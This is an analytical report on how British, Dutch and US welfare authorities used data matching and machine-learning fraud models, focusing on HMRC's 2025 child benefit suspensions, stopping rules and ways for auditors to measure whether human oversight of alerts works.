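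HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that staff had moved the employment check to "streamline the process", according to the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026). The National Audit Office heard that the main reason was staffing. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they were not available in time. HMRC considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.

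HMRC could have used the pilot's figures to estimate the harm from dropping the early check. In the pilot, the check had cleared about 13% of the matches that HMRC investigated. At that rate, about 3,000 of the 23,794 people in the rollout would lose their payments despite having a job in the UK. The actual number was 5,327. HMRC could also have used a simplified check instead, because in October it trained the new staff to carry one out within weeks.

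HMRC had a reasonable purpose in lengthening the letter, because the pilot had shown that it needed more information about people who might keep their entitlement under the agreement on Britain's withdrawal from the EU. But it sent the new letter to everyone in the exercise who had travelled to an EEA country, including British citizens who might only have been on holiday. The letter had 14 pages, up from six, and over 70 questions. Recipients also had to provide travel tickets, bank statements, a letter from a school and a summary of their medical records. HMRC did not test the form or consult its own customer service specialists. It believes that most people in the rollout received this version, but it could not say how many.

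The accidental change was in the Home Office data, where the search for absences covered the last 12 months in the pilot but five years in the rollout. HMRC did not notice until the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants who matched was about the same. It could have found the change by checking the dates in a few dozen matches. As a result, HMRC asked some parents about an absence that had ended before their child was born.

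HMRC did not report any of these changes to the cross-government board that oversaw the data sharing. It asked the board in June to approve a wider rollout and received final approval in July, weeks after the workshop. The board's members had reviewed evidence about a process that HMRC no longer intended to use. HMRC regarded the employment check as an internal matter because it took place after the data had changed hands, and the rules did not require HMRC to report changes made after the pilot. The board says it would expect to be told of major changes.

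An internal audit at HMRC in December 2025 found that the exercise also lacked a single senior owner and a forum responsible for approving the move from pilot to normal operation. HMRC told the National Audit Office that the staff at the workshop had felt empowered to make the decisions. They were trying to keep a programme on schedule with the people they had, and no procedure required them to ask what would happen to eligible parents.

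### What each suspension decision was worth

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end entitlement. It said that each suspension required a manual step by staff, who followed guidance and considered other circumstances, such as a claimant's request for more time.

That example cannot explain the original suspensions, because any request for more time came after them. Claimants learned of the enquiry from a letter telling them that their payments had stopped. When a member of staff opened a file, the remaining checks could show whether the claimant had died, had stopped receiving the benefit, was already under enquiry or was working abroad for the British state. For almost everyone else, the checks gave no evidence of where the person lived. The employment record might have provided some, but HMRC had decided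 that these staff could not interpret it.

The process left staff little to decide, because opening an enquiry meant suspending the payment. They suspended payments in all 23,794 cases, but only about 39% of those people turned out to be ineligible. An official who had looked for contrary evidence would have left some payments in place. Human involvement at this stage was little better than automatic suspension, though it may have prevented some clerical mistakes.

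Staff did more useful work later, when they assessed documents and spoke to people who called, but by then the claimants had lost income. One woman had been in intensive care with sepsis when she had supposedly emigrated, according to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*. Another had cancelled a trip to Norway because the wedding she planned to attend was called off. Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire, had no passport and had not left the country in three years, but HMRC wrote that she had moved to Spain. She thought the letter was a scam until her payment failed to arrive.

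The UK's data protection regulator told The Detail that it was considering information from HMRC. Whether the suspensions legally counted as automated would depend on the rules in force in 2025, before the new British test of meaningful human involvement. An authority can check its own process more simply by asking what an official could find in the file that would make her leave the payment in place.

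### The results, and HMRC's defence

The National Audit Office compared the two stages using all the matches HMRC investigated, including those cleared by the employment check. The figures are as of April 2026.

| | Pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the employment check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
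| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The employment check cleared 527 people in the pilot, who kept their payments throughout. In the rollout it cleared 5,327 people, but only after they had lost their payments. The National Audit Office states on its website that over 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended, a figure that appears to exclude those 5,327.

The ineligible share fell from 54% to 38%. Moving the check cannot by itself explain the fall, because both figures include the people the check cleared. HMRC attributes the fall to its decision, once problems had emerged, to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. It also says that the simplified employment check favoured claimants. Some ineligible people may therefore have kept their benefit. The longer search period may also have contributed to the fall by bringing in older absences that had already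 ended.

The figures may also contain errors in the other direction. HMRC had found about 1,000 people ineligible by the end of December, but 9,600 by the end of February. In January, Marks told the Treasury Committee that HMRC presumed people had left the country if they had not responded to its letters or calls. Most of the ineligible findings therefore seem to be based on people not replying. Many of these people probably had emigrated, since a parent in the UK would usually ask about months of missing payments, but a failure to reply is weaker evidence of emigration than a foreign address.

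Marks (2026) reported in a letter to the committee that HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases by 27 July 2026, finding 14,400 people eligible and 9,300 ineligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 people (90%) were eligible. Many people there fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin, then cross a land border where nobody records them. The pilot and the first rollout also used only flight data, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry could seem not to have returned.

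The pilot's roughly 140 Northern Irish cases should have been enough to reveal the problem there, though Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, suggested to the Treasury Committee that the pilot had missed it because there were so few. At the pilot's overall rate, about 85 of them would have been ineligible, compared with only 14 at the later Northern Irish rate. Athow's number was an estimate, and the early employment check may have hidden part of the problem by clearing people with jobs. Noticing the problem would still have required someone to count the Northern Irish cases separately.

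HMRC has a serious case for the exercise as a whole. It estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, and HMRC contacted fewer than 2% of claimants. The obvious alternative is to ask all 6.9 million families to regularly confirm their eligibility. If 1% of them forgot to reply, 69,000 families could lose their payments, nearly five times as many as the 14,400. HMRC also changed the process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, apologised and paid people what they had missed. By mid-November it had finished 76% of the cases that proved eligible, and by the end of December it had finished 93%. Gareth Davies, head of the National Audit Office, thinks HMRC should not be discouraged from finding new ways to reduce fraud and error.

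The £60 million savings figure is gross, so it leaves out the cost of running and repairing the exercise. It also depends on assumptions about time. Divided among the roughly 9,500 ineligible claims that HMRC used for the estimate, it comes to about £6,300 per claim, which is more than four years of benefit for one child at the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week. HMRC had expected £128 million from the first year, more than twice as much.

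HMRC points out that complaints remained low and that by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. This is weak evidence that the harm was small. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress, and someone who had just spent weeks proving where she lived might not want to start another claim.

### When the calls could have stopped the rollout

HMRC opened between 200 and 450 enquiries a week in August and early September 2025, then increased the number sharply. This table shows the most important weeks from the weekly figures published by the National Audit Office.

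| Week beginning | New enquiries | Active enquiries | Calls from claimants | Calls as a share of active enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 312 | 871 | 85 | 9.8% |
| 8 September | 268 | 1,755 | 141 | 8.0% |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 3,038 | 132 | 4.3% |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 5,252 | 403 | 7.7% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13.0% |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 12,507 | 1,486 | 11.9% |
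| 13 October | 4,599 | 16,850 | 2,156 | 12.8% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | 12.9% |
| 27 October | 743 | 20,004 | 3,205 | 16.0% |

HMRC expected more calls as it sent more letters, but calls grew faster than cases. Suppose it had adopted a rule to stop opening enquiries once calls in a week exceeded 10% of active enquiries. The rule would have stopped new enquiries after the week of 29 September. HMRC had opened 9,564 enquiries by then and went on to open about 14,600 more. Around 370 of these, at the end of October, did not involve an immediate suspension, so the rule would have prevented about 14,200 suspensions. If those cases were like the rest, about 8,600 of the people were eligible.

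The 10% threshold is chosen in hindsight, and the result depends heavily on it. In the week of 11 August, three more calls would have triggered the rule after only 962 enquiries. With a threshold of 15%, HMRC would have stopped only after the week of 27 October, when it had almost finished. An authority can set a threshold that is easier to defend by counting calls during the pilot and deciding in advance how large an increase it will accept.

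A call also doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, since the caller may have been ineligible, have called twice or only have wanted help with the form. The rule should therefore start an investigation. HMRC could have investigated quickly by asking experienced staff to carry out the employment check on 100 open cases. At the rate it later found, about 22 of those people would have had a job in the UK.

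The results of closed cases would have been a poor guide at this point. Of the cases HMRC had closed by the end of October, 19% were ineligible. The figure was 8% in November and December, then 41% by the end of February. People who still lived in the UK answered quickly because they wanted their money back, while those who had left often didn't answer at all. A rule that stopped the rollout whenever most closed cases were eligible would have stopped even a well-designed system in its first weeks. An authority can avoid this by judging a week's cases together once nearly all of them are closed.

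HMRC noticed the problem but was slow to stop. According to *Child Benefit*, a parliamentary answer by the Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026), HMRC became aware in mid-October of the effect of dropping the early check. In the week of 20 October it opened 5,240 enquiries, more than in any other week. It tracked calls but had no direct targets for claimants' experience, so there was no threshold at which anyone had to act. Complaints about child benefit as a whole had not increased, which is unsurprising because the exercise affected about one claimant in 300.

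HMRC also misjudged its own results, and a stopping rule works only if somebody checks the figures it relies on. While the problems were emerging, HMRC was "confident that the majority have been suspended correctly", according to Revenuebenefits' *hmrc child benefit checks*. In January it told the Treasury Committee that 17,048 people had proved eligible by the end of December, but its later table gives 12,800 for that date. It first reported 346 cases in Northern Ireland, when there were more than 800.

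A mistaken halt would have been fairly cheap. Delaying the 14,200 suspensions by four weeks would have meant paying about £600,000 to ineligible people, assuming one child each at the 2026–27 rate. HMRC could have tried to recover that money later. But halting new enquiries does not help people whose payments have already stopped, and there were 8,668 active enquiries in the week of 29 September. A stopping rule should therefore also specify when the authority will restart suspended payments while it investigates.

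### What to settle before expanding

The invented welfare office could use HMRC's experience to plan the rollout of its own detector. It would first name one person to approve the start, each increase in volume and each change to the process. The head of benefit payments might be a better choice than the head of the fraud unit, because she would have to answer for claimants' missed rent as well as for savings. HMRC's main measures were the number of non-compliant claims and the losses prevented, so a manager could do well on them while eligible families went without money.

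After the pilot, the office should submit every proposed change to this owner in writing, explaining what the changed step did in the pilot, how many eligible people the change could affect and whether the available staff can do the work. The National Audit Office similarly recommends that HMRC reassess the risks, costs and benefits whenever it cannot get the staff it planned for. If a change removes a check, uses different data or stops payments earlier, the office should test it on a small batch before using it widely.

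Such approvals can slow down improvements. A clerk who finds a wrong telephone number in the letter should be able to correct it the same day. The owner can approve such corrections afterwards, as long as they don't make it harder for an eligible person to keep her benefit. Some changes are accidental, so staff should also compare each new data file with the pilot's, including the dates, types of journey and regions it covers.

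The weekly cap on new cases should depend on the most difficult check in the process. If two experienced officials can each examine 100 employment records a week, the office can open no more than 200 cases a week, however many temporary staff are free to send letters. HMRC increased its new enquiries from 268 to 1,438 in one week, before most of the people it had contacted in August and early September had received a final decision.

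The office also needs enough completed cases to learn from. If about half the cases are ineligible, a sample of 50 gives the true share only to within about 14 percentage points, and a sample of 400 gives it to within about five. But 400 randomly chosen cases might include only 14 from a region as small as Northern Ireland. The office should include extra cases from border areas and other places where the travel records are likely to be incomplete, and report the results for those places separately.

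At first, a separate team should check every case. Once it finds few errors, it can move to a random sample. The team should check whether the person really lived abroad, as well as whether staff followed the guidance. In the 2025 rollout, even a perfect check against HMRC's guidance would have approved thousands of wrongful suspensions, because the guidance no longer required staff to find out whether the person worked in the UK.

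Finally, the office would write down the conditions for stopping the system. These might look like the following, with thresholds the office would adjust after its own pilot.

| Weekly measure | Stop opening cases if | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Calls as a share of open cases | It exceeds 10% | Recheck 100 open cases against employment and tenancy records |
| Open cases in the recheck with clear evidence of local residence | There are more than 10 in 100 | Restart suspended payments and correct the selection |
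| Eligible share in one region, among weeks with nearly all cases closed | It is 20 points above the average | Remove that region until someone finds the cause |
| Dates and sources in the data file | They differ from the pilot | Return the file and check any cases already opened |

Whoever is on duty should be able to stop the system under these conditions without calling a meeting. Restarting it should be harder and require the owner to explain in writing what was wrong and what has changed. Otherwise, a manager who is behind on the savings target may treat a halt as just a delay.

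### The 2026 restart

HMRC restarted in March 2026 with many of these safeguards. It restored the early employment check, added sea and rail journeys to the travel data, and removed people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. It also excluded cases where the child was born after the absence. The form is shorter, and claimants no longer need letters from a school or doctor. Since April they have been able to send their evidence online.

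The most important change is that HMRC no longer suspends payments at the start. Claimants have at least a month to reply, and if HMRC then suspends the payment, they have another month before it decides. An eligible person who replies by the deadline spends some time replying but doesn't lose any money. The Detail reported that one advice group told HMRC a month was tight because HMRC's letters can take weeks to arrive. Someone who mistakes the letter for a scam, as Pearson did, could still lose their payment.

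HMRC capped the work at 50 new enquiries a week, then raised the limit to 100 in the second half of April. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff called and texted people to find out whether they had understood the letters. A new working group led by a director decides when to increase the volume. The data-sharing board has introduced an annual check in which authorities must declare any variations in their process.

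The first results are moderately encouraging. Marks reports that claimants in almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by 27 July were ineligible, up from 39% in the first rollout but still below the pilot's 61%. More than half of the claimants were therefore eligible and had to prove it, but HMRC's new process makes wrongly flagging someone much less harmful.

The increase in volume is harder to defend. At 50 and then 100 enquiries a week, HMRC would have opened about 1,800 by 27 July. It had opened almost 4,100, so it must have opened well over 100 a week at some point. About 650 had been closed, so HMRC did not yet know the outcome of more than four in five. Marks calls the controlled phase successful and says that the exercise has moved into normal operation, but his letter does not include results from the quality checks, the number of suspensions, or any condition under which HMRC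 would stop again.

HMRC may also come under pressure to find more cases. Marks expects the savings to be lower than the £350 million forecast in 2024, and HMRC had promised a revised estimate for HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), published on 28 October. To limit the loss, HMRC and the Home Office are considering a longer search period, which would deliberately repeat the kind of change that went unnoticed in 2025. HMRC promises to exclude absences that ended before the claim began and to avoid investigating people twice for the same risk.

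Marks adds that the change would remain within the existing data-sharing agreement. The five-year search in 2025 also remained within it, which shows that complying with the agreement is not a sufficient test. A longer period could bring in a parent who flew abroad in 2022, came home by a route that left no record and has lived in the UK ever since. HMRC could find out how common such cases are by opening 400 enquiries with the longer period, continuing payments in the meantime, and waiting until nearly all the enquiries are closed before opening more.

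## Checking whether the oversight works

HMRC staff took a manual step before each of the 23,794 suspensions, so an auditor who checked only whether a person was involved would have found nothing wrong. An auditor needs to measure how many wrong alerts officials stop and how many real events go unnoticed. Several figures can help, but all of them can look good while the oversight is failing.

### How often officials reject an alert

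The override rate is usually the easiest figure to get, because case-handling software records it. Suppose a system raised 1,000 alerts and officials rejected 20, an override rate of 2%. The auditor asks experienced staff to recheck all 1,000 files without seeing the first decisions, and they find that 400 alerts were wrong. The officials therefore accepted at least 380 of the 400 wrong alerts, or 95%, and more if some of the 20 they rejected were correct.

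A higher override rate would not prove that officials were judging alerts better. If they had rejected 400 of the 1,000 alerts at random, they would have stopped about 160 wrong alerts and 240 correct ones. The override rate would match the error rate, but the other 240 or so wrong alerts would still have got through. The auditor therefore needs to know what share of the wrong alerts officials rejected and what share of the correct ones they accepted.

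Reading every file twice takes a lot of time, so an agency whose reviewers have accepted 980 alerts could have second readers check 100 of them, chosen at random. If 39 of those are wrong, then about 380 of the 980 are likely to be wrong, give or take 90. If the alerts were based on travel records, the second readers also need a different source to check them against.

### Time spent and agreement between reviewers

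Review times can show that a review was too short for a proper check. An official who closes a file after 40 seconds can't have compared three sets of records. But a long review wasn't necessarily careful, because the file may have stayed open over lunch, and a short one wasn't necessarily careless, because an experienced official may need only two minutes for a simple case. Averages can also hide short reviews. If nine files take two minutes each and one takes 92, the average is 11 minutes. The auditor should look at the shortest reviews and check in the access logs whether the official opened the original records.

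Having two officials judge the same file independently shows whether they apply the rule in the same way. The raw agreement rate is misleading when most answers are the same. If two officials each accept 90% of alerts without reading them, they will still agree on about 82% of files by chance. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

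If two officials would agree on 82% of files by chance, then agreement of 82% gives a kappa of zero, and agreement of 91% gives 0.5. Even with a kappa of 1, both officials can be wrong about the same files. A low kappa may mean that the rule is vague, in which case the authority should rewrite it before blaming anyone.

### Planted cases and appeals

An authority can directly measure whether officials catch a particular error, such as a missing return journey, by putting invented files with known answers into the queue. This method cannot measure how officials deal with errors that nobody thought of planting, and it is of little use if officials can tell which files are invented. A small number of files also gives an imprecise estimate. If officials catch 18 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The invented files should include correct alerts as well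 as false ones, and the software must be unable to act on them.

Reversals on appeal come with evidence and reasons that help the authority find the cause of an error. But many people with a good case never appeal, and reversals arrive much later than warnings such as the rise in calls to HMRC.

An authority can also make its appeal record look better by conceding weak cases before the hearing. Suppose 200 people appeal, and the authority concedes 120 cases and loses 20 of the other 80. It can report that tribunals overturned only a quarter of the decisions they heard, although 140 of the 200 people, or 70%, got their decisions changed.

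### Looking for misses

None of these measures covers events that raised no alert. To find those events, the auditor has to examine unflagged records, as German tax offices must do by selecting cases at random.

If a reviewer checks 300 unflagged records at random and finds no missed events, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged records contain one. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. More generally, when a random sample of n records contains no missed events, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 ÷ n, which is known as the rule of three.

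A miss rate below 1% could still mean up to 9,756 missed cases among the 975,600 recipients without an alert at the invented welfare office. The office's detector missed 500. To show that there were no more than 500 misses, the auditor would have to check about 5,850 of these recipients' records and find none, but with 500 misses she would expect to find three. She could learn more from a smaller sample by taking extra records from just below the alert threshold, where misses are more likely, and adjusting for this when she calculates the total.

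### Comparing groups of people

An alert system can work well on average and badly for one group. Comparing how often it flags each group can mislead, because the event may be more common in one group than another. Comparing precision, the share of alerts that are correct, seems fairer but also has a weakness.

Suppose a system monitors two groups of 10,000 people, with 100 events in the first and 300 in the second. It finds 80% of the events in each group, and half of its alerts are correct in both. It therefore wrongly flags 80 people in the first group and 240 in the second. Innocent people in the second group are about three times as likely to face an enquiry, even though precision is equal. When base rates differ, an imperfect system cannot in general equalise precision, detection rates and wrongful-flag rates at once, so the authority has to say which difference it accepts and why.

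### The British model for Universal Credit advances

DWP's best-documented machine-learning system has been through this kind of analysis. People who claim Universal Credit, the main British benefit for those on low incomes, can ask for a repayable advance while they wait for their first payment. After applications moved online, DWP received about 100,000 fraudulent claims for advances in 18 months. Since 2021 it has used a model to score requests before payment. The model was trained on past claims and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, and it sends the riskiest requests to an employee, who approves or declines them.

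DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), describes some good safeguards. Staff do not see a risk rating or know that the model referred the request. DWP also mixes in some requests that the model rated low-risk, which could reveal risky ones it missed. When staff approve a high-risk request, the money typically arrives a day later than it otherwise would. DWP used to pause flagged claims during the checks but stopped after complaints, according to the BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*.

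DWP says the model is 2.9 times as effective at identifying fraud as a random sample. This figure does not show the model's precision, because finding fraud in 3% of referrals against 1% of a random sample would give about the same ratio as 60% against 21%. A referral also counts as correct whenever an employee refuses payment, even if the applicant was genuine but could not produce a document.

DWP should also explain its comparison sample, which it says combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample were high-risk, the model could never appear more than twice as effective, because half the sample would be the model's own referrals. The figure of 2.9 is possible only if DWP took the same fraction of each group or adjusted the result afterwards, and an auditor should ask which it did.

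The savings are small. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), then DWP's most senior official, told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused. That is roughly 2,300 refusals a year, while Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the model scores about a million people a year.

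DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25. Schofield attributes most of the fraud prevented to controls other than the model. He also said that DWP had no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the exact share of fraudulent requests, which is why the range is so wide. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that DWP would not tell a reporter whether the savings exceeded the cost of the model.

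### What the fairness analysis found

DWP compared how often the model referred different groups in 2024–25 and how often staff then refused payment. A value of 1 means a group had the same rate as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Refusal after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
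| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 or over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 66 or over made up only 0.1% of the data, so the figure of 49 is less alarming than it looks. The results for people aged 55 to 65 are harder to dismiss. The model referred them almost three times as often as the comparison group, and their referrals were much less likely to end in a refusal. The refusal rate for non-UK nationals was about the same as for UK nationals, so genuine non-UK applicants were more than twice as likely to have their requests delayed.

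DWP's test can mislead. It treats it as a good sign when the two figures are both above 1 or both below 1, and on that basis it was satisfied with the results for couples. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 single claimants and staff refuse 40 of them, leaving 60 wrongly referred. Out of 10,000 couples, it would refer 83 and staff would refuse only eight, leaving 75 wrongly referred, so couples would fare worse than single people. Nobody can tell from DWP's ratios alone whether this is happening, so DWP should publish the underlying rates.

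DWP concluded that concerns of discrimination were minimal and that it was reasonable to keep using the model, but decided to retrain it because of the results for older people and non-UK nationals. An analysis from February 2024 had already found significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP released the February analysis only after a freedom of information request.

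Neither analysis covered race or sex. DWP makes a comparison only if at least 70% of the people in it have answered its optional equality questions, and too few of the people the model referred had done so. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP might have created systems that nobody can test for discrimination. DWP is right that a biased set of answers could give a false result, but it could put the questions directly to a random sample of referred applicants.

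A British watchdog for the rights of EU citizens has since closed its own inquiry. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that officials showed the watchdog, partly through classified information, that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model. This rules out the most direct kind of discrimination, but it does not explain the referral rate of 2.27, since other facts about a claim, such as a short history in British records, could have a similar effect. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) records that the department wrote to the Public Accounts Committee in July 2026 about the model's effectiveness, so newer figures may exist.

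### Choosing claims for Targeted Case Review

DWP's next use of machine learning affects people who already receive Universal Credit. In a Targeted Case Review, an agent asks a claimant for evidence and checks whether the payment is right. These reviews began in 2022. In 2026 DWP confirmed that it was trying out a model to help select claims for review, according to IBTimes UK.

Critics often point out that only 21% of reviews find an error. The article attributes this figure to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, but it matches a total in DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025).

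| Financial year | Reviews | Claims with an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 7,630 | 32% |
| 2023–24 | 202,130 | 48,180 | 24% |
| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 187,800 | 20% |
| Total | 1,149,940 | 243,600 | 21% |

The figure includes people whom DWP had underpaid, so it is not a fraud rate, and it relies on what agents typed in. It also predates the 2026 trial, so it cannot measure the new model's precision. The programme started with lower-risk claims from the pandemic, according to CPAG's *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, and this may have kept the share down. NAO's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that the 20% for 2024–25 was still below DWP's expectation.

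DWP's main assurance is that a member of staff will always decide what happens in a selected case. It also says that the reviews had saved £1.7 billion, that they are not fraud investigations, that existing equality standards apply, and that it will consider alternatives if the model performs badly.

Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues (2023) argue in *Targeted case reviews* that even a review that leaves the benefit unchanged is likely to cause the claimant distress and extra work, and that failing to respond is enough to trigger a referral on suspicion of fraud. Claimants have 14 days to produce evidence, sometimes including documents that are years old, according to Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*. By March 2025 about 906,000 reviews had found nothing wrong, but a correct decision by an official could not restore the time those claimants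 had already spent.

Both positions can be correct, because they concern different stages. A good model could reduce the burden on people whose claims are correct. To find 1,000 errors at a rate of 21%, DWP has to review about 4,760 claims, of which 3,760 are correct. If the model doubled the rate to 42%, DWP would need about 2,380 reviews, and only 1,380 would be of correct claims. But this benefit depends on DWP carrying out fewer reviews. If its agents carry out a million a year, 580,000 people with correct claims would still go through one.

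The Administrative Fairness Lab wants DWP to review each person at most once a year, explain its reasons better and ask for fewer documents. These changes would help however DWP selects the claims. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, they question whether the procedure can remain fair on this scale. Their interviews can identify problems but can't show how common they are. DWP could find that out by surveying a random sample of people whose claims were correct.

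To judge the trial itself, DWP should have agents review some claims picked by the model and some picked at random, without telling them which are which. It should then publish the error rates, the sums involved and the results for each group. Outsiders have had little information so far. One section of a redacted data protection assessment, quoted in the advisers' forum thread *‘There will always be a human intervention’*, contains only the assurance in that title.

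DWP also uses machine learning to offer help. One model picks out child maintenance payments that may be about to break down, so that caseworkers can step in early. DWP estimates that the model keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears, according to NAO's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tested a fraud model more openly and then abandoned it. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* covered the case in a joint 2025 investigation. The city designed the model, called Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications for closer review. It used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous claims, and left out nationality, gender and age.

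Leaving them out did not prevent bias. In tests on past cases, an early version of the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The developers reduced the difference by giving some cases more weight in the training data. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on new applications, alongside its ordinary procedure. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city ended the project that November.

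The trial suggests a fairness correction based on old files may not hold when the applicants change. Past investigations are also an unrepresentative sample, because caseworkers chose whom to investigate. Amsterdam could see both problems because it ran the model alongside the existing procedure and compared the results. It is less clear whether the new bias was lasting or partly due to chance, since a short trial produces few wrongly flagged people in each group. The city did not need to settle this, because a model that finds no more errors than staff do gives little reason to accept any new risk.

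### What public registers reveal

Outsiders can check a system only if they know it exists. Public algorithm registers list the systems that authorities use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines one register entry, in which an unnamed Dutch city describes Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and gives caseworkers a recommendation. The researchers worked with four city employees, two members of an ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society groups.

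| The entry gives | The entry leaves out |
|---|---|
| The data sets and legal articles behind the program | How the program applies them in practice |
| That caseworkers make the final decision | How much time and freedom they have to disagree |
| That the city assessed privacy and fundamental rights | Who took part, when, and what they found |
| How to complain or request documents | What happens to a complaint |

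The city let the researchers read the rights assessment. They found no evidence of violations, but they learned that the city did not track error rates. When asked which measures it used, the city had answered that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached", which it could not know without counting them. Complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the file, so the same fault could recur in many cases without anyone noticing the pattern.

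Quality staff also check whether caseworkers had good reason to depart from Avola's recommendation. One participant suspected that this pressures caseworkers to agree with it. The study had only eight participants and did not observe caseworkers at work, so it can show which questions the register entry leaves unanswered, but not how often Avola is wrong. De Troya and colleagues still consider registers worthwhile, partly because filling them in makes an authority review its own systems.

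The British government's register had 125 entries by April 2026, all but nine of them published since the start of 2025. DWP's entry on the advances model withholds information in 17 fields, including how it collects, stores and shares data, on the grounds that fraudsters could use it. Some of that may be justified, but Trendall reports that people can challenge a refused freedom of information request and have no equivalent way to challenge what the register withholds.

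An entry would be more useful to an auditor if it gave the precision, the share of wrong alerts that officials reject, the result of the last random check for misses, and the dates of any changes. Including these details would not help anyone evade the system.

### Error checks in US food assistance

American states are now spending millions of dollars on AI tools to look for mistakes in applications for SNAP food assistance. Marketplace describes the tools as untested. The 2025 budget law gives states a strong financial reason to buy them. From October 2027, a state that gets 6% or more of its payments wrong will generally have to pay between 5% and 15% of the cost of the benefits.

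States could test the software cheaply, because federal rules already require staff in every state to recheck a random sample of cases. In December 2025, West Virginia's reviewers handled 75 cases of people receiving SNAP and 93 "negative" cases, in which the state had refused or stopped the benefit, according to the West Virginia Office of Inspector General's *December 2025 Report* (2025). A state could run the software on a year of these cases, which staff have already checked carefully, and count the errors it finds and the correct cases it flags.

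The West Virginia report also suggests where the software might make mistakes. Earned income and other income were the two main causes of error, and wage data from an employer database may help with those. The third was paperwork that the agency had recorded as present but was missing from the file. A program that reads the caseworker's note would conclude the document was there. Reviewers could not finish 11 of the 75 cases because the recipient or someone else did not cooperate, so the checked answers also have gaps.

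The penalty depends on wrong payments to people who receive SNAP, and wrongful refusals count towards a separate error rate. If the software leads staff to turn away every doubtful application, the payment error rate could fall while eligible families go without benefits. A state should therefore compare its negative cases before and after it introduces the software.
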